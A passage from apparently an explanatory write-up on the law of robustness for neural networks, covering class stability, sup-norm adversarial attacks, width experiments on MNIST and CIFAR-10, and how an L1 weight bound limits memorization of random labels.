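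Unlike the regression law, the classifier theorem has a direct consequence for robust error. If the average distance to the boundary is S, at least a share 1 − S/ε of inputs lie within ε of it. The sup-norm distance is never larger than the L2 distance, so the same inequality holds for sup-norm attacks of radius ε. But the inequality is informative only when ε exceeds S. At p = n, the upper bound on S is about the size of a typical input coordinate, 1/√d, so the theorem guarantees fragility only against attacks large enough to replace most of each coordinate's value.

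Class stability, S, also does not reflect the benefit of sparsity against sup-norm attacks. For the Gaussian inputs in the earlier example, S is about 0.0285 for every linear classifier through the origin. The average sup-norm distance to the boundary is also 0.0285 for a classifier that uses one coordinate, but only 0.001 for one with equal weights on all 784.

The experiments used fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units, and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Nearly all reached at least 99% training accuracy. Estimated stability and test accuracy both rose with width and then levelled off. MNIST networks with discontinuous activations also became more stable with width.

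On synthetic Gaussian data with large variance, which weakens isoperimetry, the pattern broke down and stability fell for the widest networks. The experiments varied width but not sparsity or the number of training examples, so they do not show that pruning a wide network would remove its stability.

### A wide network with a small total weight

The law counts parameters, so it bears on hard sparsity more directly than on a limit on the L1 norm. Consider a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms,

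f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max{0, wⱼ·x},

where every ‖wⱼ‖₁ is 1, and let Λ = Σⱼ |aⱼ| be the total output weight. A sup-norm attack of radius ε changes each hidden unit by at most ε, so it changes f by at most εΛ, however many units there are.

On the Gaussian inputs above, two units with output weights 28 and −28 can compute 28x₁, a score of typical size 1, with a total output weight Λ of 56. We can split them into a million units with proportionally smaller output weights and spread 1% of each new unit's incoming weight differently over the other coordinates. The network then has about 784 million nonzero weights, but Λ is still 56 and the score hardly changes. So when the rule to be learned is simple, a network with any number of parameters can have a small L1 norm.

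Memorizing the 60,000 random labels is different. A perfect fit makes the average of yᵢf(xᵢ) equal to 1. That average is at most Λ times the best match that a single hidden unit can achieve, which by Massart's lemma is at most about

2√(2 log(2d)/(nd)) ≈ 0.0011.

Λ must therefore be around 900 or more, at any width, and this requirement grows as √n. Adding units cannot reduce it.

Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, prove a related result for deeper networks. Suppose that each unit's incoming weights have L1 norm at most B, the network has l layers, and the inputs are random points whose largest coordinate is 1 in absolute value. Then fitting random labels forces the sup-norm Lipschitz constant to be at least of order

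√( n / ((2B)^(2l) log(2d)) ).

The bound does not depend on the network's width. Such a network's sup-norm Lipschitz constant is also at most Bˡ, so for fixed B and l, no such network, however wide, can fit the random labels once n is large enough. An L1 limit can therefore stop a network with millions of parameters from memorizing noise while still allowing it to learn any rule that needs little total weight.
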